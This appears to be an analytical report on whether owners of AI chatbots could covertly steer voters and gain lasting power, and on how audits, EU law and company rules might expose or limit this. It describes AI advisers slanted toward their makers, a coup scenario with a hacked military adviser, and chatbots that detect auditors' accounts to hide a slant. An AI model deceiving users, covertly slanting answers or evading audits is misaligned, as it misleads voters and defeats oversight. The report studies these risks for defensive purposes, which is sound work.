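- Users must not notice the steering and turn against the favoured candidate.
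- Nothing may cancel it out. If an assistant used by 28% of voters pushed equally hard the other way, the change in the margin would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.24.
- The race must be close enough, which the controller has to guess in advance.

Moving users by an average of one point is harder than it sounds, because only some of them discuss elections with a chatbot. Elections and voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. At that rate, if the subject came up at random, about 40% of people who had ten conversations a week would discuss it at least once in a ten-week campaign. Those people would have to move by an average of 2.5 points to produce an average of one point across the whole group. But a smaller group probably accounts for most of these conversations. If it were 20% of users, they would have to move by five points, and people that interested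 in politics usually have firm opinions.

The best estimate from the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments is also one point, but the true effect could have been zero. The experiment was about basic income, on which people probably have weaker views than on a presidential candidate.

### Why sceptics expect very little

Research on political campaigns gives strong reason to doubt that control over information could become lasting political power. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits and leaflets. Their best estimate was that this contact has no effect, on average, on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Some early contact changed opinions, but the change faded before election day. Voters in a general election already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides,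 and cleverer arguments alone would not change that.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people are not gullible. They compare new claims with what they already believe and consider who is making them, so propaganda works mainly on those already inclined to agree. The German towns where antisemitic broadcasts backfired fit this account. A study Mercier co-wrote, which 80,000 Hours raised in an interview with Hadshar, found that most people still got their news from mainstream sources they trusted, despite the rise of AI.

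Hackenburg and colleagues add some practical limits. The median conversation in their experiments lasted 14 minutes, and people outside a paid survey seldom give a political argument that much attention. How often people see a message also varies much more than how persuasive each message is, so reaching people may matter more than writing well. This would favor the owner of a popular assistant, who already has an audience, over a campaign.

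The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots may even improve public opinion, by giving ordinary people expert knowledge they would be unlikely to find in a feed. There is some evidence for this. GPT-4 Turbo talked people out of conspiracy theories with almost entirely accurate claims, and Grok often corrected posts from Musk's own political side. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their models accurate, because businesses pay for reliable answers.

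Hadshar accepts that AI could make it much easier to find out what is true. She replies to Mercier's study that people will stop reading the news directly. She expects so much information, and such rapid change, that they will need AI to choose what deserves their attention, though most people do not get their news that way now.

A better reply is that a source people return to every day can have an effect that a single leaflet does not. Fox News added an estimated 0.3 to 0.7 points or so to the Republican vote in 2000 in the towns that received it. People also return to an assistant every day, and the comparison with television suggests its effect would be much closer to a few tenths of a point than to a landslide.

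Even if Williams is right about most subjects, whoever controls the information could still gain. A chatbot might leave its users better informed about vaccines, trade and history while misleading them about a law that would regulate its owner. The users would have good reason to trust it, because it had usually been right.

### Epistemic interference

Someone who controls information doesn't need to change votes to gain lasting political power if people fail to notice what is happening or cannot organise against it. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, calls the weakening of people's ability to notice and organise "epistemic interference". It lists four possible causes: secrecy about AI development, change too fast for people to follow, AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them, and deliberate campaigns of persuasion. Only the last has to be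 intentional. For example, an AI adviser could be biased towards its maker because nobody had checked what its training rewarded.

In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, set in the 2030s, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. People ask their AI advisers about the merger. Most of the advisers run on the two companies' own models and argue persuasively that it serves the national interest, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped.

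A technology company could more plausibly sway public opinion about a merger than steal a presidential election, because few voters have a firm opinion about mergers. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot give people a favourable view of social media, opinions moved five times as far as they did in response to the hidden arguments about basic income. A technology company's most valuable political interests tend to be similarly dull issues, such as the wording of a liability rule.

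The audience could also be very small. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some smaller groups may be a more important check on power than the general public, and asked how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in 10 or 20 years. In an example from Forethought, most of an army's staff rely on one AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because they look unstoppable, so the false report could help the coup gain real support.

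Hadshar writes that epistemic interference probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power by itself. In *New 80k problem profile*, her post introducing the article, she says she "found surprisingly little analysis" of how it could happen in practice or how serious it would be. Yet she thinks it might have an early point of no return, because a society that can no longer work out what is going on will struggle to fix anything else. Nobody has shown where that point lies or how to recognise it.

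Distrust may limit this power, because people would stop using chatbots if they became obviously unreliable. Hadshar worries about a system that is biased but still too useful to give up.

### Would the winner protect the controller?

Governments sometimes reward the media that helped them, but not always. Hungary's government rewarded friendly outlets with state advertising for years. In Russia, the businessman Boris Berezovsky largely controlled ORT, one of the channels that promoted Vladimir Putin's side in 1999, but he fell out with Putin soon after the 2000 presidential election. By early 2001 he had left Russia and sold his stake in the channel.

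Putin had good reason to turn on him. An owner who has helped one politician into office can do the same for another, and a president has police, prosecutors and regulators to deal with that threat. A chatbot company that secretly won an election for a politician would face the same danger from the winner. It could threaten to reveal the scheme, but that would expose its own crime.

The opposition would also have good reason to investigate after a narrow defeat, and might win the next election. So an alliance between a company and a government looks more stable when the government is in charge from the start, as in Hungary, than when the company helps a candidate win and hopes for favors in return. When one person both governs and owns the system, as Silvio Berlusconi did with his television channels, there is no alliance to break, but Berlusconi still lost elections.

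### From one close election to permanent rule

Keeping an unpopular government in power would take much more steering. If the government were ten points behind, an assistant used by 40% of voters would have to move its users by 12.5 points to close the gap (2 × 40% × 12.5 points = 10 points). That is a larger shift than chatbots produced in Canada and Poland, where about one person in ten reported a change in voting intention immediately after an openly persuasive conversation. The government would also have to repeat the effort at the next election.

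A government that wants to stay in office against the voters' wishes therefore needs other tools. Forethought imagines a head of state who puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with AI-designed messages. He spies on the public, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He uses the attack to claim emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. Persuasion helps him, but so do selective prosecution and emergency powers, which rulers have used without AI. Fujimori and Orbán had some of these tools and most of the news media, but still lost power.

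They lost it because other people could still act. A politician passed on a videotape, a website published a story, and voters turned out. Permanent rule would require taking away that ability for good, which proponents think advanced AI could do and television could not.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak information or go on strike. If AI systems did all of those jobs and obeyed one person, a strike by people would not weaken the ruler. Hendrycks and colleagues note that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death, whereas AI systems could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims. 80,000 Hours adds that if one state came to dominate the world, no foreign power could threaten it.

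Control over what a chatbot says does not create any of these conditions. At most it could help hide the preparations, or weaken opposition to them, while people still had the power to object. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its present abilities, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind that some companies already have. Her argument depends much more on AI replacing human labour than on AI persuading people.

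Her interviewer's main remaining objection was that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most rich and powerful people, who would lose from it and have the means to resist. Hadshar's main answers were that change might come too fast for existing institutions to respond, and that people might not understand what was happening until too late. The second possibility is epistemic interference again, the part of the argument that she says has had little analysis. She added that companies and governments are already racing for an advantage in AI, even though this encourages their rivals to race as well.

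## What could expose or limit such control?

Outside tests can catch a sudden change in a chatbot's answers but easily miss a slant that only some users see. The European Union has the strongest laws against hidden steering, and in August 2026 it classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. By mid-September, though, regulators had not approved any requests from researchers for a company's internal data. A company's promises help much less once its leaders no longer want to keep them.

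### Testing for a sudden change

Anyone can audit a chatbot without the company's help by opening accounts, asking questions and recording the answers. Such an audit can test for paid recommendations as well as political slant.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a way to detect a secret instruction in a system prompt. The auditor picks a few questions on a topic, asks each one several times, keeps the answers, and asks again some weeks later. Software turns every answer into an embedding and measures how similar the average embedding of the old batch is to that of the new one.

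Two batches of answers always differ a little, because a model words its answers differently each time. To allow for this, the software mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them randomly into two groups and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. It reports a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits produce groups at least as dissimilar as the old and new batches.

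In one experiment, the researchers prompted models to believe a conspiracy theory and let it influence their answers without mentioning it. They then asked only general political questions. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 such prompt changes and raised 2 false alarms in 114 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged. It also detected all 37 changes in a trial with a real Grok 4 system prompt.

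The test shows only that answers have changed. A routine update could trigger it, so somebody would have to read the answers to find out whether they had become slanted. It also needs a baseline from before the steering began, so it would miss a slant that had been present since the chatbot's launch. An auditor who checked 20 topics a week should expect about one false alarm among them.

Paid steering is harder to test for once it goes beyond naming a product. According to Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, software can already pick out promotional text that someone has inserted into an answer, but nobody has an established method for detecting paid framing or a gradual shift in users' tastes. They define commercial influence as a difference:

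influence = chance of recommending a product with the sponsor's intervention − chance without it

If a chatbot suggests a sponsor's tent 30% of the time, an outsider cannot tell whether the figure would have been 20% without the sponsor's money, because users see only one version of the chatbot. The company can find out by running it with and without the sponsorship.

### A slant that only some users see

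Suppose a company slants answers about a wealth tax only for users who seem undecided and live in one contested region. These users make up 2% of all users, and the answers they get score two points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The average for all users falls by just 0.04 points.

An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably miss this. If answers typically vary by about two points (their standard deviation), chance alone will usually move the audit's average by about 0.06 points, more than the slant does. But comparing the 20 or so affected users with the rest, using the same 1,000 conversations, would show a gap of two points, more than four times what chance would typically produce.

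The auditor has to think of making that comparison. Just ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether the user has children or owns a business, give 1,024 kinds of user. Opposite slants can also cancel out in an average. Timoneda found Grok 4.3's uneven treatment of liberals and conservatives only because he had given his simulated users political views.

A company might also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them better than real users' accounts. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during those tests.

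### Collecting what real users see

A company cannot easily change its behavior to fool an auditor if the evidence comes from its ordinary customers. Some of the best outside evidence that X boosted Musk's posts came from feeds that real users had shared with Milli and colleagues.

Companies have fought this method. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that the project broke its privacy rules.

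Such panels are harder to run for chatbots, because people tell a chatbot about their illnesses and marriages as well as their politics, so those who agree to share everything will be unusual. Researchers also have nothing to compare an answer from one conversation with, though they could partly solve this by asking the same question from a blank account on the same day.

### Published prompts and rules

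Publishing a system prompt exposes crude political instructions, whether they come from an owner, an employee or a government. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, so outsiders could read the July 2025 line about politically incorrect claims, and the New York Times could rerun old prompts.

The safeguard works only if the published prompt is the one in use. The method that Kröger and Barkett adapted was originally designed to answer this sort of question. An auditor with direct access to the model behind the public app could run it with the published prompt and check whether its answers differ from the app's. If they do, the auditor would have reason to ask the company for an explanation.

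Even a genuine system prompt doesn't show what the company did in post-training, and the company may use separate instructions for some users or situations. Published behaviour rules supply some of the missing information, but not what the company rewarded in training.

### ChatGPT's new status in the European Union

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot that the EU regulates as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

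By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections and fundamental rights, pay for an independent audit and publish a record of its ads. These duties concern both advertising and covert influence. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but many answers involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the rest of ChatGPT as a "related system". Only the Commission, through its supervision, or a court can settle that.

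OpenAI will also write its own risk assessment. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe other companies' assessments as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. They built a searchable library so that journalists and researchers could ask an AI assistant about the documents.

### Researchers' requests for internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator request non-public data to study risks to society. This could give outsiders information that no audit can, such as data from a company's own experiments on its users. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

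Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September that they had approved none so far (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine had written on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI Overviews. If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

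In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's early request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not shown convincingly that they could keep the data secure, and the proof of their university jobs was in a language the Irish regulator could not accept. They concede that the safeguards are reasonable for data this sensitive. But the process favours universities with lawyers and security staff, and each application covers only one platform.

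Public data should be easier to get, but Snurblog reports that about three quarters of applications to X have failed, while TikTok has approved about three quarters of its applications. X charged researchers for access and turned some away for having no institution or for working outside the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, before the 2024 European Parliament election, and fined X €120 million two years later, partly for these restrictions. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026)).

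### Laws against manipulation and hidden political advertising

Three other laws could apply to steering:

| Law | Use of control it addresses | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | covert influence, some selling | bans manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | has applied since February 2025 |
| EU political advertising regulation | paid political influence, foreign propaganda | requires labels that name the sponsor, and limits targeting | has applied since October 2025 |
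| US Federal Trade Commission Act | deceptive selling, broken promises | bans unfair or deceptive business practices | in force; the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |

The AI Act's ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission's guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", in which a system presents its arguments and explains its aims (DLA Piper (2025)). The secret promotion in the eBook experiment looks like a deceptive technique, but ending up with a second-choice book isn't significant harm. Payday loans can do more harm, and Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission guidance* gives targeting poor areas with ads for predatory financial products as an example of a prohibited practice.

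The law is poorly suited to political steering because the harm falls on the electorate as a whole, and no single voter loses much when a chatbot leaves out an argument. The Act does cover harm to groups, so a regulator could try to bring a case, but it would have to show that the slant changed people's decisions. The best experiment on hidden political arguments could not rule out that there was no effect.

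A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce the ban, and Denmark finished its first inspections in September 2026, covering telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The Commission gained powers over general-purpose models in August, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

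The EU's political advertising rules require an ad to show who paid for it and how much, and they bar sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU because they found the rules too hard to follow. An owner who slants his own chatbot doesn't have to buy an ad, and although the rules also cover some in-house messages designed to influence a vote, a regulator would need proof of that purpose. A label might not help much either, judging by the weak effect of labels on shoppers.

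American consumer law works best against companies that break their promises. If OpenAI secretly let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers after promising it would not, the FTC could call that deception. A company can reduce this risk by promising less. The FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy rather than political slant.

### When officials judge neutrality

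The main objection to regulating slant is that a government with the power to punish biased answers can also use it to demand answers it likes. History supports this objection.

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. Under President Kennedy, Democrats used it to organise complaints against right-wing radio stations. Bill Ruder, who had served in the administration, later said the Democrats had hoped to make the programmes too costly to keep on the air. Hitler, too, inherited a radio system that his opponents had put under government control.

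Officials can turn such powers against auditors too. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had published examples of big companies' ads appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation.

In the United States, the Constitution limits what a neutrality law could do. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choice of what to show in its feed is protected speech, and that the government may not override it just to achieve a better balance of views. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

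The objection is strongest against rules about content. If a law requires neutral answers, somebody has to decide whether calling a wealth tax "confiscation" is neutral, and that person may answer to a minister. A duty to publish system prompts, or to open records to several independent groups of researchers, lets readers judge the slant for themselves. Such a duty still gives officials some leverage, because a regulator that can fine a company 6% of its turnover can choose which companies to investigate. But leaving owners alone lets them decide how answers are slanted, and voters cannot remove them.

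### More competitors and more owners

Competition makes it harder for a company to let its results get worse for the sake of advertising, and it does not require an official to decide what is biased.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He let it keep Chrome and keep paying for prominent placement. The EU has gone further on data sharing. Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records from Google Search at cost-based prices for five years (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google had wanted to remove over 90% of the distinct queries from these records. Rare queries help small search engines, which otherwise see too few of them to learn what people wanted.

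Neither remedy directly protects the publishers whose reporting these systems summarise. Mehta declined to let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI products, because none had testified. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) cites a newer study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without making users any happier with their searches. Radsch works for a group that campaigns against monopolies, but Agarwal and Sen are academics outside it. If fewer independent newsrooms survive, competing chatbots will have fewer accounts of events to draw on.

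In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek suggests supporting the press with levies, subsidies and rules that make AI services link to their sources. Subsidies need independent administrators, or a government could use the money as Hungary's government used state advertising.

Limits on media ownership are an older remedy. In 2004 Congress barred any one owner's stations from reaching more than 39% of American television households. Sinclair tried to buy a large competitor, Tribune, but the deal collapsed in 2018 after the regulator questioned whether Sinclair would really give up the stations it had promised to sell. The limit did not stop Sinclair from moving the news to the right on the stations it already had.

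A similar cap on chatbots would be awkward, because a popular service would have to turn users away. Regulators could more easily block mergers. British law has long barred anyone who owns a large share of the national newspaper market from also controlling the main commercial television channel. An equivalent rule for AI might have stopped xAI from buying X.

### Public models and second opinions

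A publicly funded developer does not need advertising revenue. In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with its training data and methods. Outsiders can therefore check how much state propaganda it was trained on, whereas Waight and colleagues had to infer this for commercial models.

Apertus was weaker than the best commercial models when it came out, and a public model protects few people if few people use it. Anyone who builds a chatbot on Apertus can add a slant. A government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers, so the universities' independence matters as much as the funding.

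Large organisations can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. A parliament could have two companies' models analyse every bill, then have staff examine the points where the analyses differ. This would make it harder for one secretly loyal system to hide a loophole. The check would fail if both products ran on the same underlying model or had picked up the same slant from similar training text. It also costs more, and busy staff may stop reading the second report.

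### What binds a controller who changes his mind

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for cases their instructions don't cover. Broad values may well produce better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but they are harder to audit than specific rules. An auditor can test whether a chatbot gives both sides of a question without a verdict, but would struggle to prove that it lacked "care", another of the five values.

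The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It says Claude should refuse such requests, just as soldiers and officials could refuse orders. This responds directly to the fear that obedient AI systems could keep a ruler in power permanently.

There is some evidence that training can make a model resist the company deploying it. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted payday lenders when told to, though it sometimes recommended the more expensive sponsored flight. Claude may also refuse an order from Anthropic, its developer, but its constitution asks it not to undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it through legitimate means. It is therefore not supposed to resist retraining, and a future leadership could train a version without the clause that lets it refuse.

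Internal approval has a similar weakness. If a second employee must approve every change to a system prompt, and the company keeps a log, one person cannot secretly add a line like the one about South Africa. xAI promised this kind of review in May 2025. Seven weeks later, the company itself added the "politically incorrect" line. Review stops a rogue employee, but an owner can order the reviewer to approve a change. Even then, there are witnesses and records that a court or journalist may later use.

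How strong a promise is depends on who can punish the person who breaks it. At Anthropic, the trust that elects most of the board could replace the leadership, while nobody inside xAI can overrule Musk. A company could strengthen its promise by writing into its contracts that its answers will be independent, so that large customers could sue or leave without penalty if it broke that promise. Users of a free chatbot have little power to demand such terms, and even with them, they would need someone to discover the breach.
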